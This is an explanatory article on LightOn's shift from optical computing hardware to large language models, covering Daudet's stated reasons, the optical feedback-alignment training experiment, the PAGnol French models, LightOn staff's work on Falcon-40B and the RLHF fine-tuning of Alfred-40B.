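# Laurent Daudet on LightOn's move from optical hardware to large language models

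## The optical processor and Daudet's reasons for turning to language models

LightOn is a Paris company that sells artificial-intelligence software to businesses and public bodies. It started in 2016 with a processor that computes with laser light. Laurent Daudet, a professor of physics at Université Paris Cité who specialises in signal processing and waves, founded it with three other scientists: Igor Carron, an engineer with a doctorate in nuclear engineering from Texas A&M University; Sylvain Gigan, an optical physicist at Sorbonne University; and Florent Krzakala, a physicist at EPFL in Lausanne who works on machine learning. Carron was chief executive, and Daudet was chief technology officer and later deputy chief executive. LightOn listed its shares in Paris in November 2024. Daudet gave up his operational duties on 1 September 2025 but kept his board seat, as LightOn (2025) announced.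 Carron resigned on 9 July 2026, when LightOn (2026) appointed Jean-Philippe Baert chief executive.

LightOn changed its business to large language models. A language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple arithmetic. It reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and learns from large amounts of text to predict the next one. To train a model, engineers repeatedly feed it text, measure the error in its predictions and slightly adjust all its parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce that error. Most of this work is multiplying lists of numbers (vectors) by tables of numbers (matrices). It is usually done on a graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does thousands of such multiplications in parallel. GPT-3, the model that prompted LightOn's change, came from the American company OpenAI in May 2020 and has 175 billion parameters.

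### How the optical processor works

LightOn called its device an optical processing unit (OPU). In the workshop slides *Photonic computing for large-scale AI applications*, Daudet (2025) traced the idea to an experiment in Gigan's laboratory, where the founders realised that laser light passing through a cloudy material performs a useful mathematical operation.

The input is a vector x. A laser beam hits a chip with about a million tiny mirrors, each of which tilts to send its share of the light onward or discard it, so the beam leaves the chip carrying x as a pattern of ones and zeros. The beam then enters the scattering material, where light bounces so many times that every mirror contributes to every point on the far side, with a strength and delay that depend on the path. Waves add, so the light arriving at point i is the sum Mᵢ₁x₁ + Mᵢ₂x₂ + … over all the mirrors, which is row i of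 a matrix M multiplied by x. A camera records the resulting speckle of bright and dark spots. Cameras measure intensity, the square of the wave's amplitude, so the output is y = |Mx|².

Some calculations need Mx itself, not its square. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) recovered it from extra camera readings. They chose a fixed reference pattern r and computed |Mr|² + |Mx|² − |M(r − x)|². The squares cancel, leaving twice the overlap between Mr and Mx. Dividing by 2|Mr| then gives a quantity linear in x, as a matrix multiplication should be.

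The entries of M are random, which is useful for some purposes. Multiplying data by a random matrix, called random projection, changes the number of dimensions while roughly keeping the distances between data points. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that n points can be projected into a number of dimensions of order log n / ε² while keeping all their mutual distances to within a factor of 1 ± ε. A program can then work on the smaller version of the data. In a lecture on 3 November 2021, *Promises and challenges of massive-scale AI*, Daudet gave the example of spotting anomalies in the thousands of signals that monitor a data centre. The number of operations an electronic chip needs for a random projection grows with the square of the dimension, while the OPU needs one flash of light for any dimension that its pixels can accommodate.

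The headline speed follows from Daudet's own numbers. A million input pixels and a million output pixels give 10⁶ × 10⁶ = 10¹² coefficients. The device performs about a thousand such multiplications a second, which makes 10¹⁵ operations a second, for a power draw that LightOn put at 30 watts. LightOn's official figure was 1,500 trillion operations a second, and the hardware that Wang and colleagues describe bears it out: 912 × 1,140 mirrors, 2,048 × 1,088 camera pixels and 340 frames a second, with a multiplication and an addition for each coefficient, come to slightly more than that. (Their supplement prints 4.6 × 10⁹ operations per frame; their pixel counts give 4.6 × 10¹².)

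Daudet qualified the figure in 2021, noting that the device is analog and non-programmable and that its operations are "not directly comparable to Flops", the floating-point operations by which engineers rate GPUs. Wang and colleagues give the reasons in more detail. Each usable projection took four passes through the device. The inputs could take only three values and the outputs had 8 bits, much coarser than the numbers GPUs usually handle in training. Users also cannot choose the matrix, as they can on a GPU. The peak figure also applies only to a problem that fills every pixel. In the language experiment described below, the OPU ran at 6 billion operations a second, about 1/250,000 of the peak.

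The fixed matrix matters most for language models. A trillion coefficients is nearly six times the parameter count of GPT-3. LightOn's *The $1,000 GPT-3*, an unsigned company post of June 2021, makes the comparison explicitly, saying that the hardware offers the equivalent of two trillion parameters "for free". But the entries of M depend on the positions of the grains in the scattering material, so no one can adjust them individually when the network makes a mistake. Everything a model has learned is contained in the adjusted values of its parameters, so an OPU cannot hold a trained GPT-3, or a trained model of any size. LightOn acknowledged in the same post that the OPU's weights are "fixed by design", and proposed to leave the adjustable part of the work to ordinary processors.

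### The reasons Daudet has given

In an undated interview with Orange, the French telecoms company, Daudet said GPT-3 had prompted the move to language models. It could solve tasks it had not been trained for, and he and his colleagues concluded that such models would have a major impact on every profession that works with text. In the November 2021 lecture, he called the new models a "gamechanger" for business and described a worldwide race "led by giants".

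Daudet argued there that the cost of computing kept smaller firms out of the race. He estimated that training GPT-3 took 3 million GPU-hours, on a type of GPU that the chipmaker Nvidia had introduced in 2017, and cost 5 to 10 million dollars. That is equivalent to running a thousand GPUs for about four months, at roughly $1.70 to $3.30 an hour each. He expected the cost to grow. He cited 2020 research on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve in a regular way as their size, data and computing budget increase, and contrasted it with the slowing progress of silicon chips. In the abstract of the lecture, he wrote that scaling up "will require new hardware and optimized training algorithms".

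If computing power is the obstacle and silicon is slowing down, a company with an optical processor has good reason to keep building it, and Daudet asked his audience, "Can the OPU help for GPT-like computing?" By 2025 he had added a commercial reason for working on language models. LightOn's staff had to learn to train them on GPUs before they could test whether the OPU would speed anything up, and while learning they "realized there was an immediate market for it". This is the only one of his stated reasons that explains why the company would sell language models without the hardware, and it does not depend on whether the optical method works.

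Daudet gave a similar account in the interview with Orange. He said LightOn had not meant its 40-billion-parameter model to become a product, but companies soon asked for it. In both accounts, LightOn found its customers by accident while pursuing a research question.

### When the change happened

Daudet has given two dates for the change. He told Orange in an interview that LightOn "changed course in the summer of 2020". In the 2025 slides he wrote of a "2021 pivot", which he described as "decoupling hardware and software", with the hardware continuing as internal research. LightOn's *Document d'enregistrement* (2024), the registration document for its stock-market listing, for which Carron took responsibility, also dates the strategic decision to specialise in generative AI to 2020.

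LightOn's publications from those years show that it was still planning to rely on optics. In August 2020, at the end of the summer in question, *Light-in-the-Loop*, a poster by Launay, Poli and colleagues for the Hot Chips symposium on processor design, proposed the OPU as a way to train networks on the scale of GPT-3. Daudet and the other three founders were co-authors. In March 2021 LightOn brought to market a version of the OPU for use on customers' own premises. Two months later it released PAGnol, its French language model. The announcement (LightOn, 2021) described the company as a "maker of photonic co-processors for large-scale AI" and promised more powerful models "leveraging LightOn's massively parallel photonics hardware to boost training and inference" (inference is the running of a finished model). Carron, not Daudet, provided the announcement's quotation, and he went further,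 saying that "LightOn's technology will be key in future infrastructures" for models of extreme size.

In its June 2021 post, LightOn aimed to cut the cost of training GPT-3 to $1,000, a ten-thousandfold reduction. The company reasoned that ordinary progress in chips might cut the cost a hundredfold within a decade, and that new hardware and algorithms would have to provide the remaining factor of a hundred. It added that no foreseeable technology could reasonably train a fully scaled-up GPT-4, by which it meant a model of about 10 trillion parameters. OpenAI released a model called GPT-4 in March 2023, trained without optical hardware, but has never disclosed its size.

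LightOn installed an OPU in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, under a pilot programme with the national computing agency GENCI and the research centre IDRIS. Daudet's lecture slides date the installation to November 2021. The public announcement, *LightOn Photonic coprocessor integrated into European AI Supercomputer* (2021), appeared on Carron's blog, Nuit Blanche, on 21 December. According to TechRadar's *This powerful supercomputer can now run on light instead of electric current*, selected researchers were to use the device over the following months, and language processing was among the planned uses.

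These dates are hard to reconcile with the order of events in Daudet's 2025 slides. In the slides, LightOn first asks whether the OPU could speed up GPT-3, then installs one in a supercomputer "to find out", then learns to train models on GPUs and discovers the market, and then pivots in 2021. But LightOn had trained PAGnol on Jean Zay by May 2021, at least half a year before the OPU arrived there. If the pivot did happen in 2021, the company made it before it could have learned much from the pilot. In *Hardware and software challenges for massive-scale AI*, a May 2022 talk at the physics laboratory CERN, Daudet (2022) still presented the OPU and the language models side by side, and repeated that larger models would need new hardware.

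LightOn probably changed direction gradually. It seems to have taken up language models in the second half of 2020, as much to find an application for its processor as to build a business, and to have separated the two in 2021 or later. If so, summer 2020 is a reasonable date for the start of the language work but at least a year too early for the end of the optical programme. The registration document, written to present a generative-AI company to investors, does not clearly distinguish the two events. LightOn may well have decided to separate them months before Daudet or Carron said so publicly, so their later statements do not rule out the 2021 date.

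### Training a language model with light

The eventual answer to the question Daudet asked in 2021 depends on a training method in which a fixed random matrix is not a disadvantage.

In a neural network, layer l multiplies the output aₗ₋₁ of the layer before it by a weight matrix Wₗ, adds a constant bₗ and applies a simple curve g:

hₗ = Wₗaₗ₋₁ + bₗ, aₗ = g(hₗ)

After each prediction, the training program computes the error e at the output and changes the weights of each layer l by ΔWₗ = −η δₗ aₗ₋₁ᵀ. Here η is a small step size and δₗ is an error signal that determines the direction of the change. Backpropagation, the standard method, and direct feedback alignment (DFA), the alternative that LightOn used, differ only in how they obtain δₗ for the layers below the last.

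| | Backpropagation | Direct feedback alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Error signal for layer l | δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ g′(hₗ) | δₗ = (Tₗ e) ⊙ g′(hₗ) |
| Matrix involved | the next layer's weights, which change at every step | a random matrix, fixed from the start |
| What must come first | the error signal of the next layer | only the output error e |

(The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and g′ is the slope of the curve g.) Backpropagation must work backwards through the network one layer at a time, while DFA sends the same output error to all the layers at once, through a random matrix for each layer. This works even though a random matrix contains no information about the network, because the forward weights drift during training towards values for which the random feedback points in a useful direction. This drift is the "alignment" in the name.

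The OPU computes the product Tₗe. The adjustable weights Wₗ stay in the GPU's memory, where the training program can change them, and the scattering material supplies only the feedback. Training doesn't require measuring the entries of T, as long as they stay constant. They stayed nearly constant over the 20 hours of the main experiment, with a correlation of about 0.97 between the patterns at the start and at the end. The finished model runs on ordinary chips.

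In 2021 Daudet described this kind of optical training as restricted to "small" models. Wang and colleagues, who include all four founders, used it to train a transformer, the design behind the GPT models, with 40 blocks of layers and 1.07 billion parameters. About 330 million of those parameters received the optical signal directly. Ordinary backpropagation carried the signal onward within each block, and the last block and the output layer learned by backpropagation alone. The network was trained on about 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue, so it had nearly 900 parameters for every token. It processed only 24 tokens at a time, compared with 1,024 for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

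The model's error fell steadily over two passes through the text, though more slowly than with backpropagation, and the model did better than a control in which only the last block was trained. It learned the layout of a script, with speakers' names in capitals and a line break after each speech, and produced increasingly recognisable words and phrases, but the lines had little logical connection with one another. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the 24-token window, which they chose for speed. The number of optical projections grows with the number of tokens in the window, and each projection takes about the same time however small the vectors are. With a window of 1,024 tokens, the same training would have taken over a month. Even with 24 tokens, it took about 20 hours, compared with about 2 for backpropagation on a GPU. The supplement gives 10 hours per pass compared with 28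 minutes, which would put the gap closer to twentyfold.

In December 2025, Daudet summarized the experiment as "It trains!", and beneath that he wrote "modest performances" and "10x slower than GPU on LLM". His assessment carries some weight because he is a founder and co-author, and it matches the data in the paper. He was more positive about a second experiment, in which the group trained a network to predict surface temperatures from emissions. Its vectors had tens of thousands of entries, closer to what the OPU is built for, and the results came close to the best published ones. But he noted that training was "still slow" because the projections were too small.

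Optical DFA may still prove faster than backpropagation for very large networks. Wang and colleagues timed the training of simple, fully connected networks on artificial data. Optical DFA became faster at 96 layers of 3,080 neurons each, taking 13.09 milliseconds per example against 13.39 for backpropagation. The advantage held up to 2.7 billion parameters, and they expect it to cut training time by around 24 per cent at very large scale. On this basis Daudet wrote that optical DFA "has the potential to outperform" backpropagation for future large models.

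More than two-thirds of that energy saving comes from the DFA algorithm, which also runs on a GPU with no optics. Backpropagation used 26.1 joules per example, DFA on the GPU 21.6, and DFA with the OPU 19.6. In the same paper, adding the OPU made DFA about 50 times slower when the random matrix measured a thousand by a thousand, and still 1.9 times slower at ten thousand by ten thousand, the largest size that fitted in the GPU's memory. The case for the optical hardware therefore rests on matrices too large for a GPU to store, but Wang and colleagues put the requirements of current frontier models about a factor of ten below the OPU's million inputs and outputs. The timings also don't measure the quality of the trained model, and according to the paper, DFA generally does worse than backpropagation for the same amount of GPU computing. LightOn had hoped in 2021 for a saving of a factor of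 a hundred, far more than the quarter measured here.

Research on the algorithm has continued without the optics. *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* (Caillon et al., 2026) closed much of the gap to backpropagation by steering the feedback towards the network's true derivatives, which seems hard to do with a matrix that no one can adjust. Carron announced on his blog in May 2026 that the optical paper had appeared in *PNAS*. By then LightOn had long been selling software that runs on GPUs. In his slides of December 2025, Daudet labelled the optical work "Back to the lab".

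## PAGnol, the French language model of 2021

LightOn trained PAGnol, its first language model, in early 2021 and announced it on 4 May. The name combines *pré-apprentissage génératif*, French for the "generative pre-training" in GPT, with the surname of the novelist Marcel Pagnol. *PAGnol* (Launay, Tommasone et al., 2021), the paper describing the model, has eight authors. Seven worked at LightOn, and the eighth, Djamé Seddah, belongs to Inria, the French national institute for computer science, whose ALMAnaCH team studies language processing. Neither Daudet nor any other founder is an author. The team trained PAGnol entirely on GPUs in the Jean Zay supercomputer, using time granted by GENCI. The grant's reference number begins with 2020, which fits Daudet's date for the start of the language work.

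Daudet's role was to present PAGnol. In the abstract of his November 2021 lecture, he wrote that LightOn trains large language models "in an efficient manner" and gave PAGnol, "the largest language model in French", as the example. He began the abstract with GPT-3 but did not say that PAGnol could match it. In the interview with Orange, he called PAGnol simply LightOn's first language model. He mentioned it before he mentioned the release of GPT-3, although LightOn trained PAGnol after that release.

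### The four models and what they cost to train

PAGnol is a family of four GPT-style models, which process text from left to right. The largest, PAGnol-XL, has 1.5 billion parameters, as many as GPT-2. Each model trained for one pass over about 30 billion tokens of French text from CCNet, a filtered collection of web pages.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Training compute (PF-days) | Perplexity on French Wikipedia |
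|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAGnol-S | 124 million | 12 | 0.3 | 43.4 |
| PAGnol-M | 355 million | 24 | 0.7 | 37.5 |
| PAGnol-L | 773 million | 36 | 2 | 34.8 |
| PAGnol-XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 3 | 28.9 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 29 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely tokens. The largest improvement comes between L and XL, but size is probably not the only reason. XL can also take in 2,048 tokens at a time, compared with 1,024 for the others, and it encodes token positions differently.

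The compute figures, in petaflop-days (PF-days), are easy to check. For every token, a model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, which for PAGnol-XL gives

6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10⁹) = 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations.

One PF-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is about 3 PF-days. The same sum for GPT-3, which went through 300 billion tokens, gives

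6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

That is about 3,650 PF-days, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports 3,640. GPT-3 therefore took nearly 1,200 times as much computing as PAGnol-XL, with 117 times the parameters and ten times the text. OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens. Although slightly smaller than PAGnol-XL, it took 27.5 PF-days, about nine times as much computing.

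Launay and colleagues report using 62,000 GPU-hours in total for their pre-training experiments. At the hourly prices implied by Daudet's estimate for GPT-3, that would have cost roughly $100,000 to $200,000, about a fiftieth of his estimate. LightOn overcame the cost barrier he described by training a much smaller model on a machine that the French state provided.

Through the project, the company learned to train models too big for one GPU. PAGnol-XL did not fit in the 32 gigabytes of memory on each of Jean Zay's GPUs, so the team wrote its own GPT code, split the model across several GPUs and moved part of the data to CPU memory. This was presumably some of the GPU training experience that Daudet later said had revealed a market.

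### The scaling law for French

Daudet's word "efficient" refers to the team's method for choosing how long to train. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which he cited in his lecture, implies that, with a fixed amount of computing, it is better to train a large model and stop early than to train a small one until it stops improving. PAGnol-XL received about a fifth of the computing it would have needed to stop improving, and 1.3 times the optimal amount given by the scaling-law equations. Its training used about as much computing as that of the base version of CamemBERT, an earlier French model with 110 million parameters.

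The saving applies mainly to XL. All four models were trained on one pass through the same text, so the smaller ones got more than the rule's optimal amount of training, 2.5 times as much for L, 3 times for M and 9 times for S.

The team also fitted a scaling law of its own for French:

L = (k/C)^α

L is the loss, the model's average prediction error, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. C is the training compute, k is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute rises. Launay and colleagues found an exponent of 0.036 for French, against 0.050 for English in the earlier work. (They print both with a minus sign, which belongs to the equivalent form L = 3.40 × C^−0.036.)

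Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−α, which cuts it by about 2.5 per cent for French and 3.4 per cent for English. Cutting the loss by a tenth would take about 19 times the compute in French and about 8 times in English. If the French law held up to GPT-3's compute budget, which is far beyond the range of the fit, the extra compute would lower PAGnol-XL's loss by a little over a fifth.

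Launay and colleagues suggest that French may be harder to learn because its words take more forms and its sentences are longer on average. But they warn that the French and English exponents come from different datasets, code and hardware. They also had to leave L and XL out of the fit because the supercomputer ran the training in several sessions, and some restarts lost the optimiser's record of earlier steps, which distorted the curves. XL would have been hard to compare with the English models anyway, because it encodes positions differently. The team trained two extra models smaller than S to fill out the data, so the French exponent comes from four models of at most 355 million parameters. That is too little evidence to establish that French needs more computing than English.

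### Test results

The team tested PAGnol mostly after fine-tuning, which means training a copy of the model further on examples of each task. It did best on FLUE, a set of French classification tasks. PAGnol-XL correctly classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative in 94.2 to 95.4 per cent of cases, depending on the type of product. GPT-fr, a French model of the same design with 1 billion parameters, scored 91.4 to 92.6 per cent, and CamemBERT-large, with 335 million, scored 95.4 to 96.0 per cent. On the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, PAGnol-XL scored 81.8, GPT-fr 77.9 and CamemBERT-large 85.3.

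The gap was much wider on FQuAD, where a model answers questions about passages from French Wikipedia. PAGnol-XL had an F1 score of 68.5 out of 100, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. CamemBERT-large reached 92.2, and even CamemBERT-base, which had the same training budget as PAGnol-XL, reached 88.4. CamemBERT reads a passage in both directions at once, which suits this task, but it can only fill gaps in a text and can't write freely as PAGnol can.

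Launay and colleagues conclude that their models perform in the same range as "their English counterparts". The English models they tested were versions of GPT-2, which was then two years old. They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, which is about the size of PAGnol-M, on the English test that FQuAD imitates. It scored 68.1, while PAGnol-M scored 59.0 on FQuAD. PAGnol needed about four times as many parameters to match GPT-2 medium's score. The comparison is rough because the tests use different questions and languages, but it doesn't support a claim that the French and English models perform equally at the same size.

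Launay and colleagues' boldest claim was that PAGnol-XL had set a new "state of the art" for summarisation in French. They based it on OrangeSum, a task in which a model writes short summaries of news articles. ROUGE scores count the single words (ROUGE-1) and pairs of words (ROUGE-2) that a summary shares with one written by a journalist, and measure the longest sequence of words the two have in common (ROUGE-L). The only model in their table from outside the PAGnol family is BARThez, a French model designed to turn one text into another. Kamal Eddine, Tixier and Vazirgiannis (2020), in *BARThez*, had tested two more models on the same task.

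| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAGnol-XL | 31.17 | 12.86 | 22.50 |
| BARThez | 31.44 | 12.77 | 22.23 |
| mBART | 31.85 | 13.10 | 22.35 |
| mBARThez | 32.67 | 13.73 | 23.18 |

PAGnol-XL scores 0.09 points higher than BARThez on ROUGE-2 and 0.27 higher on ROUGE-L, but 0.27 lower on ROUGE-1. mBARThez, a multilingual model with 458 million parameters and extra training in French, beats PAGnol-XL on all three scores, so PAGnol-XL did not hold the record on the published figures. The BARThez team used a search that compares several possible continuations at each step, while PAGnol always took the most likely next token, so PAGnol might have scored higher with the same method.

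None of these tests compares PAGnol with GPT-3. Müller and Laurent (2022) compared the three smaller PAGnol models with GPT-3 in *Cedille*, which presented their own competing French model. They did not fine-tune the models. On FQuAD, PAGnol-L had an F1 score of 17.7, against 39.5 for "curie", a version of GPT-3 thought to have 13 billion parameters. The summarisation results were erratic, and PAGnol-L scored higher than two versions of GPT-3 and lower than two others. Müller and Laurent warn that small changes in the wording of a prompt affected the scores.

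PAGnol did better at predicting text. PAGnol-L's perplexity on French Wikipedia articles, measured per byte so that models with different tokens can be compared, was 1.73. This was better than curie's 1.81 and not far from the 1.66 of the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. PAGnol had apparently learned written French well for its size, but it had not learned to carry out a task on request, the ability that had drawn Daudet to GPT-3.

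### Offensive text and the change of dataset

The team first trained PAGnol on OSCAR, a collection of web text already used for French models such as CamemBERT. The resulting model produced offensive and explicit text even from neutral prompts. Launay and colleagues report that the opening "Bonjour je suis" ("Hello I am") often led to pornography.

OSCAR's makers had sorted pages by language with a program but had not filtered them for quality. An audit that Launay and colleagues cite found explicit content in 0.5 per cent of the French portion. Such content had mattered less for CamemBERT, which doesn't generate open-ended text. The team switched to CCNet, which also scores each page with a language model trained on Wikipedia and drops the pages least like Wikipedia.

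The usual classification tests would not have revealed the problem, since the medium model scored 94.4 per cent on book reviews with either dataset. The difference appeared when the models wrote text. On OrangeSum, the small model's ROUGE-1 score was 22.8 with OSCAR and 26.5 with CCNet.

Launay and colleagues did not measure how often either version produced offensive text, and they say the CCNet models are "certainly not immune". In 2021 they promised a more detailed investigation, and they repeated the promise word for word in the 2022 conference version. Müller and Laurent measured the toxicity of several models in French, but not of PAGnol. The change of dataset very likely helped, although no published figure shows by how much. LightOn also released the small and medium OSCAR models for research.

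### The "largest French model"

In its announcement, LightOn called PAGnol-XL the largest model trained for French. This was true in May 2021 if it meant models built specifically for French. GPT-fr, the nearest rival, had two-thirds as many parameters. GPT-3 could also write French and was more than a hundred times larger, but OpenAI had trained it on many languages.

The claim held for about six months, until Cedille was announced on 15 November 2021 by GGBA (2021), an agency that promotes business in western Switzerland. Cedille, which Müller and Laurent later described, has 6 billion parameters, four times as many as PAGnol-XL. The Swiss firm Coteries built it by further training an existing English model on 78.7 billion tokens of mostly French text. By the same formula as before, this French stage alone took about 33 PF-days, eleven times the total compute for PAGnol-XL.

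Daudet gave his lecture twelve days before that announcement, so his description was still accurate. In December, Carron wrote on Nuit Blanche that LightOn had trained "the largest French language model ever", called Auriga, and offered it through the PAGnol demonstration site. By then the claim was true only of models trained from scratch. The conference version of *PAGnol* (Launay, Tommasone and colleagues, 2022) adds that qualification and mentions the Swiss model in a footnote. Daudet's abstract for his May 2022 talk at CERN repeats most of the November text but leaves out PAGnol's name and the claim to have the largest model.

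The largest model's size also mattered less to outside users than the announcement suggested, because LightOn at first let them download only the three smaller models. Wissam Antoun, a doctoral student in the ALMAnaCH team, created LightOn's *pagnol-xl* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2024, nearly three years after the announcement. All four models are now available there under a licence that allows commercial use. LightOn says in its *PAGnol* model card, the description that accompanies the download, that it provides the models so that others can reproduce the research. It adds that they are not the current state of the art and are not meant to be.

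## Alfred-40B and the Falcon model beneath it

In the two years after PAGnol, LightOn learned to train much larger models and began charging for their use. In 2022 it offered Muse, a service that let customers' software send text to its models and get text back. Muse used a family of models named VLM-4, which worked in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. ActuIA, a French news site about artificial intelligence, described them as "some of the most powerful language models on the market" but gave neither their sizes nor any test scores. LightOn also released a French model that year, Lyra-fr, which it called "state-of-the-art" in the timeline on its page *Deliver Amazing GenAI to Enterprise*.

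Daudet wrote in *Cloud souverain* (November 2022) that European cloud companies did not offer Nvidia's most powerful GPUs, so LightOn ran its clients' models on an American cloud. He added that BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that a large research group had trained on Jean Zay, was too big to run on French clouds at all. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM needs about 350 gigabytes of GPU memory. A model with 40 billion parameters needs about 80, so it is far easier to install for a customer.

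Also in 2022, LightOn built Noor, an Arabic model, with the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi. In his 2025 slides, Daudet called it the world's first large language model in Arabic. LightOn's staff later worked with TII on Falcon, the family of models from which LightOn made Alfred.

### Falcon-40B

Falcon-40B is a GPT-style model with 40 billion parameters. TII released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use and modify it commercially. Training began in December 2022 and took two months on 384 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, according to Microsoft's *tiiuae-falcon-40b*, which reproduces TII's model card. The model went through one trillion tokens, so the formula used above for PAGnol gives

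6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²³ operations,

or about 2,800 PF-days, the figure that Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) report in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*. That is nearly 900 times the computing for PAGnol-XL, but only about three-quarters of the computing for GPT-3.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Falcon-40B was trained on 25. The 2020 scaling laws had favoured large models and short training, but research published in 2022 found that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow together. Falcon-40B's training followed the newer advice fairly closely.

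About 82 per cent of Falcon-40B's training text came from RefinedWeb, a dataset that Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) describe in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their software first discarded sites on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, most of them pornographic, violent or related to gambling. It then extracted the main text of each page without menus and advertisements, kept pages in the right language, and removed repetitive or machine-written text. Finally, it deleted near-copies of whole documents and identical passages that appeared in different documents. These steps removed nearly 90 per cent of the original documents and left about five trillion tokens of English.

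Penedo and colleagues chose simple rules over the language-model scoring used to build PAGnol's dataset because such scoring can introduce its own biases.

The other 18 per cent of Falcon-40B's text came from books, online conversations, computer code and technical writing. Only about 16 billion tokens, or 1.6 per cent of the total, were in French, roughly half as many as PAGnol was trained on.

### LightOn's part in Falcon

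*The RefinedWeb Dataset* has nine authors. Five of them gave LightOn as their employer in June 2023: Guilherme Penedo, Daniel Hesslow, Alessandro Cappelli, Baptiste Pannier and Julien Launay, who was first author of the PAGnol paper. The other four worked at TII. The longer Falcon paper appeared five months later. It has 14 authors, including the same five, but lists TII as the only affiliation, and its appendix describes what each author did.

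| Work on Falcon | LightOn staff, by their June 2023 affiliation | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Training software | Pannier, Hesslow | none |
| Pretraining runs | Pannier, Launay, Hesslow | none |
| Hardware checks | Pannier, Launay, Hesslow | none |
| Web data | Penedo, Cappelli | Cojocaru, Malartic, Alobeidli |
| Books, code and other chosen data | Cappelli | Goffinet, Malartic, Cojocaru, Alshamsi |
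| Computing infrastructure | Penedo | Mazzotta, Goffinet |
| Evaluation | Launay, Hesslow | Malartic |
| Leadership | Launay | Almazrouei, Debbah |

So everyone credited with the training software and the pretraining runs had been at LightOn. TII staff did much of the data work and shared the leadership, and TII published the model as its own. The appendix covers all three Falcon models, the largest with 180 billion parameters, so some of the five may have changed employers before the work ended. The June affiliations are probably right for Falcon-40B, which finished training in early 2023. None of LightOn's four founders is an author of either paper.

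### Daudet's "own model"

Daudet told Orange that LightOn had "developed our own model, which has 40 billion parameters". The interview is undated but probably took place in mid-2023. The interviewer begins with LightOn's announcement of a generative-AI tool for businesses, and LightOn presented that tool, Paradigm, at the VivaTech trade fair in June 2023. Orange's *Machine learning* index page also lists the interview directly above articles about ChatGPT and about AI ethics in 2023. Daudet did not mention Alfred, which came out at the end of July.

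He did not mention Falcon or TII either. He described the training data as text from Common Crawl from which LightOn had removed advertising, violent and adult content, and duplicates, a description that closely resembles RefinedWeb. He said that this cleaning "perfected our model" after training, but it makes sense only as a step before training. The quantity fits less well. He spoke of 500 billion words, or about 670 billion tokens at the usual rate of about three-quarters of a word per token, while Falcon-40B was trained on a trillion tokens, 820 billion of them from the web.

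He may have been giving a rough figure, or he may have meant a separate model LightOn had trained for customers. LightOn's other statements don't settle the matter. In its registration document, LightOn says it developed 12 large language models between 2020 and 2024 and includes Alfred among them, so it used "developed" for a model it had fine-tuned from Falcon. Daudet's 2025 slides list LightOn's contributions to open-source models, including PAGnol, Lyra and Alfred, but not Falcon. Neither that list nor the company's timeline includes any other model with 40 billion parameters.

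Daudet most likely meant Falcon-40B or a model fine-tuned from it, since the size, data cleaning and dates all fit. If so, "developed" fairly describes what LightOn's engineers did, but "own" is misleading, because a foreign institute jointly led the project and owned the result, which a reader of the interview would not learn. If he meant a separate model, his statement may be literally true. Either way, his sentence leaves out at least two years of work, because in May 2021 LightOn's largest announced French model was still PAGnol-XL.

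### How LightOn made Alfred

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and may well respond to a question with more questions. LightOn fine-tuned Falcon-40B to act as an assistant and released the result, Alfred-40B-0723, on 31 July 2023. In an unsigned announcement, *Introducing Alfred-40B-0723* (2023), the company called it the first version of Falcon made with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). LightOn's *Model Card for Alfred-40B-0723* credits six employees, led by Axel Marmet. None of them was among the five who had worked on Falcon.

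RLHF normally has three stages, and LightOn tested the model before and after fine-tuning and again after the last stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the words of good answers that people have written. The engineers then train a reward model, a second network that gives an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It learns from pairs of answers of which a person preferred one, by reducing

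−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This quantity is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the rejected one.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the language model writes answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-scoring answers more probable. In the usual form of the method, what it tries to increase is

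r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the probability the current model gives the answer and π₀ the probability before this stage. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Without it, a model tends to find odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. LightOn set β to 0.01. A third network, the value model, estimates the score to expect, so that the updates depend on whether an answer did better or worse than that. PPO also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, here 20 per cent. LightOn used 1,024 answers per round and at most 200 rounds, so Alfred learned from no more than about 205,000 of its own answers.

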